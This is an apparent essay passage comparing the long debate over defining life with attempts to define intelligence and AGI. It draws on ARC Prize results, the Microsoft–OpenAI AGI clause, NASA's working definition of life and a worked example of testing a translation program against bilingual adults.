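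The model was the same both times, so the 37-point gap comes entirely from the set-up. Standard software makes it easier to compare companies fairly, but the higher score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do, because a person who forgot the reason for each move after making it would also do badly at a new game. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

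This result comes closer to a clear finding about human level than either executive's announcement, because it has a specified task, measure and human standard. Astra worked out these unfamiliar games more efficiently than the median human on nearly every level. The result also weakens the objection that such systems learn slowly, though only for this kind of learning. ARC Prize warned, when explaining what the test is for, that mastering it would not prove AGI, so it would be hard to describe a harder successor as an excuse.

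### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. When Microsoft invested a billion dollars in the company in 2019, OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets a standard for work rather than intelligence, and it doesn't specify which humans count or how to measure the value of what they do. Chen and colleagues object to such economic standards, regarding profitability as a possible result of general intelligence rather than part of it.

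On 28 October 2025 the companies revised their agreement. Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. If OpenAI announced that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Willison (2026), a software developer who has collected the successive versions of the wording, quotes a further term that gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. If a panel had agreed with Brockman in September 2026, Microsoft would have lost those rights more than four years early.

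The two companies therefore had opposite interests in an early announcement, which explains why they wanted someone independent to decide. A panel can settle a borderline case with a yes or a no. But it would still have had to choose which humans to use for comparison, which work to count and how to measure performance, and another panel could reasonably have chosen differently.

No panel will have to decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI, because Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI terms of their agreement on 27 April 2026, after saying in February that those terms were unchanged. Under the current agreement, set out in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to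 a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, explains that these words remove the condition that tied the payments to AGI, and The Decoder also reports that the AGI clause is gone.

When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, his words did not change what either company owed the other, because their contract now runs to fixed dates.

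## How scientists and philosophers have tried to define life

Biologists began trying to define life long before anyone tried to define AGI, and they haven't agreed either. More than 100 definitions exist, according to *Reflections on keywords definition life and origin* (2025), and many contradict each other. The definitions are also hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares three attempts, and each produced a different list of types.

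In 1651 Thomas Hobbes described life as a motion of limbs, and asked why a watch, which moves itself with springs and wheels, should not have an artificial life. The vitalists opposed such mechanical views and held that living things have something extra, such as a special fluid or force. If they had been right, life would have been easy to define. Vitalism survived into the twentieth century, long after a chemist had made urea, a substance in urine, from a non-biological salt. As biologists gave up on the extra ingredient, they had to define life by what living things do or how they are organised, but non-living things do many of the same things.

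### Fire, mules and prions

Many modern definitions of life rely on metabolism, which means taking in matter and energy, using them and getting rid of waste. A candle flame does all of this. The biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out that a flame also keeps its shape while the molecules in it constantly change, as a body does. Definitions taken from physics also fit some nonliving things. Living things create order inside themselves while making their surroundings more disordered, but so does water when it freezes into crystals and gives off heat. Requiring a constant supply of energy rules out ice, which stays frozen in a cold place without one, but it doesn't rule out the flame.

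Other definitions require a living thing to organise and maintain itself. Some chemical mixtures also organise themselves. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, for example, rings of colour form and spread through a dish on their own. A stricter rule might require a system to produce what it needs to continue, but a candle flame arguably does this by melting and vaporising its own wax. A rule that demanded complete self-sufficiency would exclude parasites, which depend on their hosts.

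Defining life by the ability to reproduce excludes mules, which are nearly always sterile. It also includes things that are not alive. A candle flame can light another candle, and a fragment of a crystal can start new crystals in a suitable solution.

Evolution by natural selection is a better criterion for excluding flames and crystals. It requires offspring to inherit differences that affect how well they survive and reproduce. A flame's size and colour depend on its fuel and air supply, not on the flame that lit it, so it inherits no differences that selection could act on. But a mule also fails this test, because it has no offspring.

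Viruses and prions are borderline cases. A virus is a package of genetic material that does nothing by itself, but a cell it infects will make copies of it. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins of the same kind misfold in the same way. Read loosely, the four criteria give these results:

| Case | Metabolism | Self-maintenance | Reproduction | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
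| Candle flame | Yes | Arguably | Yes | No |
| Crystal | No | No | Arguably | No |
| Mule | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Virus | No | No | Inside a cell | Yes |
| Prion | No | No | With a host's proteins | Yes |

The mule and the flame can refute these four criteria, because nobody doubts that a mule is alive and a flame is not. Each criterion misclassifies at least one of them. Both count as alive under metabolism and self-maintenance, neither does under evolution, and only the flame does under reproduction. The virus and the prion can't refute any of the criteria, because scientists disagree about whether they are alive.

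Combining the criteria doesn't help. Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, required reproduction, evolution and metabolism together. This excludes the flame, but it still excludes the mule, because adding requirements can only exclude more things. Counting anything that meets at least one requirement as alive would include both the mule and the flame.

We could treat life as a cluster concept and count how many of the features something has. On the four features in the table, the flame scores three and the mule only two. Biology textbooks get better results from longer lists. If we add "made of cells" and "has genes", the mule scores four and the flame still scores three. These extra features work well because all familiar organisms on Earth have them, but that doesn't show that life has to have them.

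### A single ancestor

All known living things descend from one common ancestor, so scientists have a sample of only one. In lecture slides, the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the "n = 1" problem. Suppose a biologist examines a million species and finds DNA in every one. They all inherited it from the same source, so they are not a million independent pieces of evidence that life needs DNA. Similarly, a linguist who knew only the languages descended from Latin might conclude that every language has verb endings that change with the person, although Mandarin has none.

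The same doubt applies to carbon and water. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned against "Earth chauvinism", the assumption that life elsewhere must share our biochemistry. Other scientists think chemistry allows few alternatives, so life everywhere would be much like ours. Both views fit what we find on Earth, so studying more species here will not show which is right.

Laboratory work can help a little. Birch cites 2012 research on synthetic genetic molecules that can carry inherited information and evolve, which suggests that DNA and RNA are not the only molecules that could do this. But the researchers copied these molecules with enzymes adapted from living things, so they did not make a second, independent example of life.

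The problem matters most to people looking for life beyond Earth. In *Find life on other planets*, Ball imagines scientists finding something like a microbe with no DNA or proteins. They could describe its chemistry in detail and still have no agreed definition for deciding whether it was alive.

### NASA's working definition

A definition of life relies less on Earth's chemistry if it describes a process that could work with other molecules. The best-known definition of this kind is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Walker, in *Life doesn't have to be biological*, calls it one of the most popular definitions among scientists. People often describe it as NASA's official definition and credit it to Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who studies the origin of life.

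Joyce gives a more modest account of the definition's origin in *Forming a Definition for Life* (Mullen, 2013). Around 1992 he sat on a panel of 12 scientists advising the manager of NASA's exobiology programme. They kept talking about looking for life and making it, so they thought they should have some idea of what they meant by "life". They didn't think a rigorous definition was possible, and they never voted on the one they discussed. It became famous because Joyce mentioned it in the foreword to a 1994 book. He said NASA didn't use it to award funding or choose instruments.

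The panel had a reason for each part of the wording. "Darwinian evolution" covers several items on the usual lists, because nothing can evolve this way without reproduction, inheritance and variation. It also implies metabolism, since copying takes energy. "Chemical" excludes computer programs. In the biologist Thomas Ray's project Tierra, for example, programs copy themselves with small changes and compete for computer memory, and Ray considers them alive. The panel left such programs out because NASA did not expect to find computers on Mars.

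"Self-sustaining" is the part of the definition people most often misunderstand. Joyce explains that it refers to information. Everything that guides the system's evolution must be part of the system and must itself be able to evolve. The term doesn't mean that life needs nothing from outside, since every organism needs outside energy. Researchers can make RNA evolve in a test tube by adding proteins that copy it, but these proteins evolved elsewhere and can't evolve in the tube, so by this rule the RNA isn't alive. A virus on its own isn't alive either, because it relies on information in the cell it infects, though the virus and the cell together qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, says the definition might include viruses, and someone who reads only the short definition could reasonably reach either conclusion.

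The words "capable" and "system" are meant to deal with sterile animals such as mules. Joyce says that the population, not the individual, has to be capable of evolving, which is reasonable because no single horse evolves either. But if the definition applies only to populations, it can't distinguish a living horse from a dead one. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining 'Life'*, accept that someone could separate "life" from "living entities" in this way, but want a better reason for the distinction than that it saves the definition.

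Joyce's own laboratory produced a harder case, a set of RNA molecules that copied themselves and evolved. In his view, all the information they needed was in the system. Taken literally, the definition counts them as alive, but Joyce didn't, because they had not evolved any new functions. He thought the word "capable" needed expanding, but he couldn't say how capable a system had to be. A system that evolves for 40 minutes and stops seems different from one that evolves for 40 million years until an asteroid destroys it. Some people want to require "open-ended" evolution, but Joyce thought that was too strict, since a big enough asteroid would end life on Earth too. When he doubted the result the definition gave, he used his own judgement about what life is to correct it.

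The definition may also exclude things we would want to include. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that early cells might have had a metabolism and divided in two before they had any means of copying genetic information exactly. Few researchers favour this theory, but if we found such cells on another planet, we would probably not call them lifeless just because they could not yet evolve by natural selection.

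A spacecraft also can't wait for evolution to happen. When NASA's two Viking landers looked for life on Mars in 1976, they tested for metabolism instead. In one experiment, a lander added nutrients containing radioactive carbon to the soil and checked for radioactive gas, which microbes would give off as they fed. Gas appeared, and the head of the biology team later wrote that these results alone would almost certainly have passed as evidence of life. But another instrument heated soil to up to 500 °C and found no organic molecules, the carbon compounds that all known life contains. Most scientists concluded that unusual chemicals in the soil had produced the gas.

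The second instrument was not designed to detect life. Cleland and Chyba point out that its result had a powerful psychological effect because people assumed that life required organic molecules. Later research suggested that the instrument would have missed about a million bacterial cells in each gram of soil. So the scientists had tested for life using a definition based on metabolism, then largely settled the question using one based on Earth's biochemistry.

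NASA's definition remains useful even though a lander can't apply it directly. Organic molecules can form without life, so Joyce thinks a search should also look for molecules that could store information, such as long chains with an irregular pattern. *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life* (Schoenmakers, 2023) describes the definition's vague wording as another advantage. Chemists and biologists may understand "self-sustaining" differently and still use the definition to discuss their work with each other. However, the vagueness doesn't help them decide whether a particular thing is alive.

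### Water before chemistry

Cleland, a philosopher, and Chyba, an astrobiologist, think scientists will go on arguing about how to define life until they have a general theory of it. In their view, a definition analyses a concept people already have. This works well enough for "bachelor", because people invented the category and bachelors have no hidden nature to discover, but not for a natural kind, which is a category that exists in nature whatever people think about it.

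Water is their main example. Before anyone knew about molecules, people could define water only by properties such as being wet, clear and tasteless. Other liquids might share those properties, and different people would choose different properties. Alchemists called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or "strong water". Once chemists had a theory of molecules, they could identify water as H₂O, which also explained why ice and steam are the same substance and why sea water differs from stream water. Nobody could have discovered that water is H₂O by thinking about the word "water". If life is a natural kind, people who define it by metabolism or reproduction are in the same position as people who defined water by its taste.

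Cleland and Chyba admit that life may not be a natural kind. If it isn't, no theory will ever settle what life is, and any definition will be a choice about how to use the word. The biologist Daniel McShea suspects that life, like happiness, has many aspects that vary separately.

Schoenmakers replies that the argument assumes a definition must state strict conditions that cover every case. A working definition doesn't have to, so scientists can use one before they have a theory. The example of water supports him. Chemists could find out what water is made of only because people already roughly agreed which liquid to test. Biologists likewise need a rough idea of which chemical systems to study before they can develop a theory of life.

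Cleland also fears that a definition could stop scientists from noticing unfamiliar forms of life. The reaction to Viking's failure to detect organic molecules suggests this worry is reasonable. She now recommends tentative criteria for spotting things that deserve a closer look. In practice, these don't seem very different from a working definition that allows exceptions. She and Schoenmakers would both let scientists begin with a rough description and change it later.

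### Machery's dilemma

The philosopher Edouard Machery (2011) argues in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* that anyone who tries to define life must be defining either the everyday concept or a scientific one. He thinks the everyday concept can't be defined and that defining a scientific one is pointless.

His case against defining the everyday concept of life comes mostly from psychology. People recognise typical members of a category faster than unusual ones, so they identify a robin as a bird more quickly than a penguin. Consulting a definition would not explain the difference. If "murder" meant "kill intentionally" plus some further conditions, we might also expect people to take longer to process it than "kill", but experiments found no difference. Most psychologists now think people classify things by how closely they resemble familiar examples, or by what would best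 explain their features. On these accounts, something does not need any particular feature for people to call it alive.

Scientific concepts can be defined, but Machery expects different fields to define life differently. Origin-of-life researchers want a lenient definition that covers things simpler than any modern cell. People who build artificial life need a demanding one, because a program that met only a lenient definition would not convince anyone that it was alive. They also don't care what a living thing is made of, whereas scientists looking for life on other planets often search for particular molecules.

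Machery sees no good way to choose between the different fields' definitions. We could prefer the one closest to the everyday concept, but the definitions would mostly disagree about borderline cases, which the everyday concept doesn't settle. We could count something as alive only if it met every field's definition, but that might leave only the obvious cases, which were never in dispute. Accepting anything that met at least one definition would just add another, more lenient definition to the list.

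Different interests don't always lead to different definitions, though. Cooks, chemists and engineers want different things from water, but they can all accept that it is H₂O. A successful theory of life might lead biologists to agree on a definition in the same way. Machery doubts it, because there is rarely only one useful way to classify things in nature. We can't know who is right until someone produces such a theory.

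Definitions can still be useful even if he is right. Schoenmakers gives the example of astronomers who study planets around other stars and can mostly measure only light, so they use a definition based on gases that carbon-based life would be likely to produce. A doctor deciding whether a patient has died needs a completely different rule, and neither field would gain from using the other's. Machery has some sympathy for letting each field use its own definition, but says this means accepting that nobody can choose between them. It does mean accepting that there may be no single definition of life, but the separate ones can still be useful.

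Quanta Magazine reports that some philosophers regard this solution as a cop-out. One published criticism is that definitions made for particular purposes can't unify biology or tell us what life really is. Schoenmakers answers that biologists have explained a lot about living things without a unified theory. That is true, but people who ask whether a strange object from Mars is alive may not be satisfied with three answers, each for a different purpose.

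### Does research on life's origin need a definition?

The biologist Jack Szostak (2012), in *Attempts to Define Life Do Not Help*, argues that people who study how life began can ignore the question of how to define it. They want to know how chemistry turned into biology, which happened in many stages. Each stage raises questions that experiments can answer, and deciding at which stage life began would not answer any of them. He thinks any such line is arbitrary, and that researchers tend to draw it where their own speciality begins.

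He adds that a boundary that looks sharp from a distance blurs when scientists study it closely. His example is Darwinian evolution. Cells whose genes gave them useful abilities were certainly evolving. Before them there were probably protocells, simple compartments containing genetic molecules that copied themselves but did nothing useful for the compartment. Some of these molecules would still have become more common than others. Earlier still, genetic molecules may have copied themselves in open water or on mineral surfaces, and those that were easier to copy would have spread. Even the first assembly of such molecules would have favoured some sequences. It is hard to say at which of these stages evolution began, so defining life by evolution doesn't give it an exact starting point.

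But at least one definition has influenced experiments in this area. Machery mentions chemists who in 1998 used the definition associated with Joyce in their work on self-copying molecules. They concluded that the number of copies should grow exponentially, because Darwinian selection seems to require it. Suppose one kind of molecule doubles every hour and its rival doubles every two hours. If they start with one copy each, there will be 1,024 of the first and 32 of the second after ten hours, and the first will soon take over almost completely. If the first instead gained two copies an hour and the second gained one, there would be 21 and 11 after ten hours. Selection would be weak, because the first would never become twice as common as the second.

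Szostak could answer that the chemists in this example needed only the idea of selection, not a definition of life. Chemists who wanted their molecules to evolve would need exponential growth whether or not they called the result alive. That seems right, but the definition still gave them a reason to aim for evolution rather than, for example, a better metabolism. Szostak makes a strong case that scientists can study the origin of life without agreeing on where it began. His broader claim, that definitions have contributed nothing to understanding that origin, is harder to accept if they help researchers decide what to try to build.

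### Sixty-eight experts

In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) tried to map the disagreement by collecting definitions of life from 68 researchers, including biologists, physicists, computer scientists and philosophers. They asked for no more than three sentences and allowed people to argue that life can't be defined. The answers varied widely. Chris Adami wrote that "Life is information that can replicate itself". František Baluška's definition was "Living Cells and All Their Constructs". Chris Fields proposed that something is alive if systems that consider themselves alive consider it alive too.

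Three language models then compared the definitions two at a time, scoring each pair from −1, for fundamentally opposed definitions, to 1, for definitions that matched. Each model scored all 2,278 pairs six times, and a pair's final score, *r*, is the average of its 18 scores. Bender and colleagues turned *r* into a distance with the formula √(2(1 − *r*)). Definitions that match perfectly are at a distance of 0, those with a score of 0.5 are at a distance of 1, and complete opposites are at a distance of 2.

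A program grouped the definitions by these distances, starting with each definition by itself and repeatedly joining the two closest groups. It took the distance between two groups to be that between their most dissimilar members. The researchers stopped the process when further joining would have combined clearly different ideas, which left eight groups. The two largest contained 45 of the 68 definitions. One emphasised systems that pursue goals and process information, and the other systems that use a flow of energy to organise themselves. A smaller group of four expressed doubt that a universal definition was worth seeking.

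The boundaries between the groups are not very reliable. The three models produced between seven and 11 groups when used separately. Any two of them agreed in 71 to 76 percent of cases on whether a pair of definitions belonged together. Sorting the definitions at random into groups the same sizes as the final ones would have produced about 64 percent agreement, because most pairs are in different groups in any sorting. In supplements to the version that Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2026) published in the journal *Biological Theory*, one analysis puts Adami in a group with two other people, and another puts him with eight.

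Bender and colleagues plotted the definitions on a flat map and found that many lay between groups. They describe the result as a continuous landscape, and conclude that their analysis presents life itself as continuous rather than as a set of distinct categories. A continuous landscape is a fair description of the opinions. Many experts combine ideas about energy, information and self-maintenance, so their definitions overlap instead of forming a few separate schools. The method would make some gradation likely anyway, because the models scored each pair of definitions on a continuous scale.

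The conclusion about life doesn't follow, because the models compared definitions, not organisms. If a jeweller, a banker, a miner and a chemist defined gold, their answers might mix colour, price, weight and chemistry in every proportion, and a map of them could be continuous. But every atom of gold has 79 protons, and an atom with 78 is platinum. Likewise, nearly identical definitions from all 68 experts would not have shown that life has a sharp boundary.

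About 54 percent of the experts' definitions treated life as continuous rather than something a thing either has or lacks. McShea thought that earthworms are probably very alive, viruses much less so, hurricanes only a little and rocks hardly at all. But the researchers chose the participants by hand and say the group doesn't represent any field. Two participants co-wrote the study, including Levin, who had already argued for a continuum of minds. Most researchers see a difference of kind instead. In July 2026, *Defining Life*, by Kofman, Adami and colleagues, published the emails that many of the participants had exchanged. In them, they still disagreed, including about whether a definition is possible or would be useful.

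Evidence that life is a matter of degree has to come from studying things with some of a cell's abilities but not others, such as Szostak's protocells.

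## What the case of life shows about defining intelligence

Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007) asked in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* what hope there is of defining intelligence if researchers can't even agree about life. Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, was more optimistic than his question suggests, because he thought formal definitions of intelligence already existed. The astronomer Caleb Scharf is less optimistic. He writes in Scientific American's *The Information of Intelligence* that scientists have no very good definition of life or of intelligence, and no basic theory of life from which to derive one. Both writers treat life and intelligence as hard to define for similar reasons. They are partly right, but drawing a line at human-level intelligence raises problems that biologists never face. That line is also easier to measure than the boundary of life.

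### What the two problems have in common

Very wide definitions of life include things that few people would call alive. Schmidhuber gives the example of cars, which count as living things under many definitions because they multiply and change from one model to the next. Cars need factories and workers to multiply, but animals also need a complicated environment to reproduce. He saw no obvious fundamental difference between an organism with its instructions in DNA and a car with its instructions in a builder's manual in the glove compartment. Wide definitions of intelligence similarly include thermostats and bacteria, which few people would call intelligent.

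Giving up on a universal scale doesn't remove the difficulty of defining intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a "pluralist" view in which each creature's abilities make sense only in its own surroundings. A desert ant, for example, finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions, a method that would work badly in a forest full of obstacles. But if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, every surviving species is intelligent, and the word "loses discriminatory power".

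Narrow definitions tend to be based on the most familiar example. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* calls this the small sample problem. Biologists can hardly avoid it, because they know only one example of life. People who define intelligence can avoid it more easily, because octopuses evolved their abilities separately from ours and engineers have built machines that work differently from both. Yet many definitions still require language, self-awareness or another trait that people happen to have. The problem is harder to avoid when defining intelligence as broad as a person's, because until recently humans were the only example.

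"Life" and "intelligence" both have borderline cases that further facts don't settle. Biologists know a great deal about viruses but still disagree about whether they are alive, and two people can agree about everything a language model has done while disagreeing about whether it is intelligent. Research continues despite such disagreements. Chemists study the origin of life without agreeing on when it began, and engineers improved translation programs without agreeing on whether translation requires intelligence.

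### A line through the middle of a crowd

Most researchers regard living and non-living things as different in kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although some accept degrees of "lifelikeness". Intelligence is easier to grade. We often say that one person is more intelligent than another, but rarely that one is more alive, and we usually mean the latter figuratively.

A definition of life has to separate living things from nonliving things. Someone who asks about human-level intelligence is looking for a threshold much higher on the scale, among people who are all already intelligent. Biology has no equivalent question, since nobody needs to know whether a new species is as alive as the median organism.

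Few kinds of thing are near the edge of life, so biologists can classify most of what they find without settling the definition. Human scores, by contrast, are most concentrated around the median. If they follow a bell curve, a program at the median that improves by a tenth of a standard deviation overtakes about 4 percent of people, while the same improvement at two standard deviations above the average overtakes only about half a percent. A slightly easier test or a slightly different sample can therefore change the rank of a program near the median considerably.

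But once someone names the comparison group, the task and the scoring method, they can find the median by testing and counting, whereas counting would not show whether a virus is alive. "Human level at translating letters" can therefore be a clearer idea than "alive", even though "human-level intelligence" is much less clear.

Biologists also have something to rely on when definitions fail. All known organisms share an ancestor and still have nearly a hundred genes in common for the machinery that makes proteins. A biologist who finds a strange microbe in a pond can look for cells and DNA, and doesn't need a theory of life. No such check exists for intelligence. Coelho Mollo (2022) argues in *Intelligent Behaviour* that a definition meant for several sciences should not favour any species, origin or kind of internal mechanism. Serpico (2018) goes further in *What kind of kind is intelligence?*,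 arguing that general intelligence doesn't match a real division even within human psychology, and that we needn't treat intelligence as a natural category at all.

This makes it less likely that intelligence will turn out to have a hidden nature, as water did. Still, a theory can unify things that have no parts in common. Birds and aeroplanes have very different wings, but the same aerodynamics explains both. Oldenburg and colleagues call people who expect such a theory of intelligence "realists". A realist can say that an ant and a person walking home are both solving the problem of planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist replies that the ant has no such problem and that a human observer has read it into the ant's behaviour. The realist's description would deserve more confidence if it predicted something new about ants, and the same test can fairly be applied to calling ants intelligent.

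Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, define intelligence by the work it does, regardless of the mechanism that does it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides this work into predicting what will happen and steering events towards an outcome. Prediction is fairly easy to grade by comparing forecasts with what happened. Steering is harder to grade because agents can aim at different things. For example, one translator may try to keep every detail of a poem while another tries to keep its rhymes, and a judge ranking them has to decide which goal matters.

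### Seven responses to disagreement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven ways to respond when experts keep disagreeing about how to define life. People can advocate their own definition, look for the most comprehensive account, stipulate a new term, divide the concept into several kinds, accept that the word has several meanings, settle for a more modest project, or drop the concept. People have made corresponding proposals about intelligence for all seven.

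Scharf tentatively advocates a measure that compares the lasting information a species produces outside its genes with the information in its genes. For example, Shakespeare's 37 plays contain 835,997 words, whose order his DNA did not specify. Scharf's figures also suggest how quickly such information now accumulates. If each base pair of DNA holds two bits, single copies of the genomes of 7.5 billion people hold about 6 × 10¹⁸ bytes in total. People's devices produce about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes a day, so they pass that total in less than three days. Scharf hopes the ratio might help us judge machines, but a translation program has no genome to compare with its output. The measure also describes whole species, so it could not rank two people.

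Coelho Mollo looks for what existing definitions of intelligence share. Many mention at least one of four features, which he combines into a description of behaviour. An intelligent system behaves appropriately in a variety of circumstances, adjusts when circumstances change, pursues goals it plausibly has and learns from its past. It must do so "often enough", but he doesn't specify how often because he thinks that depends on when calling something intelligent is useful. A program that only recognises objects is too specialised to qualify, and presumably so is one that only translates. He prefers this vague threshold to the view that nearly everything is slightly intelligent, because he wants the word to pick out something distinctive that needs its own explanation. His description fits what scientists already mean by intelligence, but it doesn't help identify the human median, because every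 ordinary adult satisfies it.

Introducing a new term avoids arguments about the old one. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence*, from the website Facing the Intelligence Explosion, uses "optimization power" for an agent's ability to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments. If Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, that person could achieve many more goals without becoming more intelligent. The article therefore defines intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used.

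This division can produce odd rankings. Suppose one translation program scores 90 and uses ten units of electricity, while another scores 45 and uses one. The first gets 9 points per unit and the second gets 45, so the second counts as five times as intelligent, although anyone who needed an important letter translated would choose the first. Nobody can show that a stipulated definition is false, but people who dislike its results can ignore it and keep arguing about "intelligence" in the ordinary sense.

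### Rosenbloom's three kinds of intelligence

Astronomers dealt with a similar problem by dividing a concept. Until the Renaissance, "planet" included the Sun and the Moon. Starting in 1992, astronomers found many objects similar to Pluto, and in 2006 they redefined the word to separate typical planets from dwarf planets.

Rosenbloom has made the most developed proposal of this kind for intelligence. Each of his three levels, which he sets out again in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings* (2026), has an "essence", a set of features that people with different definitions could agree are necessary. The essence of *immediate* intelligence is rationality in the present situation. *Cumulative* intelligence adds lifelong learning, and *full-spectrum* intelligence adds many more capacities, including feelings, collaboration and education.

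A program that chooses good Czech words when translating an English letter has some immediate intelligence. If it also improves when users correct it, it has some cumulative intelligence. It falls far short of full-spectrum intelligence, because it has no feelings and has never collaborated with anyone. Two people who disagree about whether it is intelligent may mean different levels, and recognizing this may end their dispute. Rosenbloom allows for programs that only partly meet a description, since he thinks real minds, natural or artificial, approximate the three essences to varying degrees.

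The three kinds still don't set a standard for human-level intelligence, because each specifies which abilities to look for but not how much of them is enough. Ordinary adults have all three kinds, so the scheme can't separate a good translator from a bad one. Rosenbloom also tentatively suggests that all three have adaptivity in common, but that criterion is about as broad as the definitions that include bacteria. He drew the three kinds from existing definitions using his own judgement, and says that consulting other researchers would be better in the long run.

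Another option is to let one word have several meanings and rely on context. Chen points out that computer scientists already do this with "complexity", which refers to the time or memory an algorithm uses but generally to the number of layers in a neural network. This causes little trouble as long as nobody compares the two, but people do compare programs with people. If "intelligent" means "knows a lot" when we compare two programs and "learns quickly" when we compare two people, it is unclear what it means to call a program more intelligent than its user. Chen therefore wants one meaning that works for both comparisons.

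### Intelligence as a human label

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam come close to recommending that scientists use the word "intelligence" only for people. They think it is a label humans put on a set of separate traits that helped our ancestors survive. Our ancestors benefited from noticing who could plan, make tools or escape a leopard, because these were good people to copy, befriend and follow. The traits need not go together in other species, so a sea otter's use of a tool is poor evidence that it can count or plan ahead.

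They compare intelligence with a rainbow, which exists only for an observer at the right angle to the sun. In their view, we see intelligence when something solves a problem in a way that surprises us. California ground squirrels look clever when they chew old rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur, which disguises their scent from snakes. They look stupid when they freeze in front of a car, but freezing usually protects them because many predators notice movement. Both habits help squirrels survive, and the difference in how clever they look comes from us.

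Surprise probably explains why some animals get more attention than others, but it is less convincing as an account of what we mean by intelligence. Nobody is surprised when a world chess champion wins a game, yet most people still think the champion is intelligent. The rainbow comparison also has a limit that Desmond and Haslam don't discuss. Where a rainbow appears depends on the observer, but anyone with the right instrument can measure the wavelengths of its light. Similarly, people may disagree about whether a program is intelligent and still count the same number of mistakes in its translation.

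Desmond and Haslam expect people to keep describing one another as intelligent. For other species and machines, they would rather study how each came to do what it does, and what success means for a pigeon or a horseshoe crab. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that a pluralist might study how dangerous an agent is to others, how efficient it is in its surroundings and how innovative it is compared with other agents. These questions are more specific than "how intelligent is it?", although someone still has to choose which surroundings to assess the agent in and which other agents to compare it with.

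Coelho Mollo admits that he is tempted to drop the word "intelligence", especially since researchers have failed for a century to agree on what it means. He keeps it because he thinks a shared concept could help psychologists, biologists and AI researchers use one another's results. Dropping it would certainly make this harder, since a psychologist studying memory and an engineer studying search might not realise that they had anything to discuss. It would make very little difference to someone who only wanted to know whether a program translates well.

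### Waiting for a theory

Other researchers think a definition will have to wait for a theory, or that the theory should be built first. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) compares the state of AI with the crisis that Bertrand Russell caused in mathematics. Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Mathematicians eventually agreed on formal rules for sets, known as ZFC, that avoid this contradiction. Hutter thinks AI similarly lacks agreed foundations, and that making a vague concept rigorous usually brings a great advance.

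The comparison helps his case less than it seems to. Mathematicians went on doing correct arithmetic while the foundations were in doubt, just as engineers have gone on improving programs. Hutter also has a formal theory of intelligence, but its scores depend on a choice of reference machine that nobody knows how to settle, so people may not agree on even a precise theory.

*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* says that people are even further from a precise definition of generality than of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares consider humans obviously more general than fruit flies, but they say nobody has a mature theory of what this means, though they would like one. A clinic with a pile of letters to translate can't wait decades for such a theory, as a philosopher could.

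### Three questions about a translation program

The practical alternative is an ability profile, which reports separate scores without adding them up. The physicist Max Tegmark imagines someone proposing an "athletic quotient", a single number that would decide every Olympic medal. The idea is silly because a person strong enough to lift 500 kilograms is probably too heavy to win at gymnastics. In *What is intelligence?*, Vastola (2025) uses the example to argue that there may be as many ways of being intelligent as there are goals.

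*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a profile of ten abilities, each with a measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty can come from badly written tasks, tests that measure the wrong thing, or a system that answers differently each time. According to the paper, such a profile can't replace tests of the actual job. The profile covers what a system can do, but users also need to know what the system tends to do.

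Suppose a clinic wants to translate letters from English into Czech and somebody asks whether a new program is as intelligent as a person. The clinic can replace this with three questions that it can answer:

1. What share of bilingual adults translate the clinic's ordinary letters worse than the program does?
2. How often does the program make a serious mistake, such as a wrong name or dose, compared with those adults?
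3. If a page is missing, how often does the program point this out without being asked, compared with those adults?

The clinic recruits 20 bilingual adults. Judges who don't know who translated what give the program a higher average mark than 14 of the adults, which puts it at the 70th percentile. With only 20 people, the true share of bilingual adults the program would outscore could be from about 46 to 88 percent, so the clinic can't be sure that the program is above the human median.

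The program makes serious mistakes in 6 of 200 letters (3 percent), and the adults make them in 8 of 400 (2 percent). Chance could easily explain this difference. The clinic would need about 3,800 letters from each side to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between 3 and 2 percent.

The third result is much clearer. When the clinic removes a page from each of 40 letters, the program points out the missing page in 6 letters and the adults in 33. The program might well notice more missing pages if told to look for them, but the question was what it does without being told.

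The clinic now knows that the program is probably better than most of these adults at ordinary letters, that comparing serious mistakes would take more testing, and that somebody should count the pages first. A single score would not show why the pages need counting. If the clinic later finds that the program struggles with handwriting, it can add a fourth question without revising a definition of intelligence.

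Even these questions need careful testing, and the clinic needs human judges for the second. Many researchers score translations automatically by comparing them with a human translation, but Kim and colleagues found that such methods are bad at detecting wrong names. They replaced names in the human translations with other names of the same type. In 23 percent of cases, even the most reliable method they tested scored a translation higher against the altered version than against the correct one.

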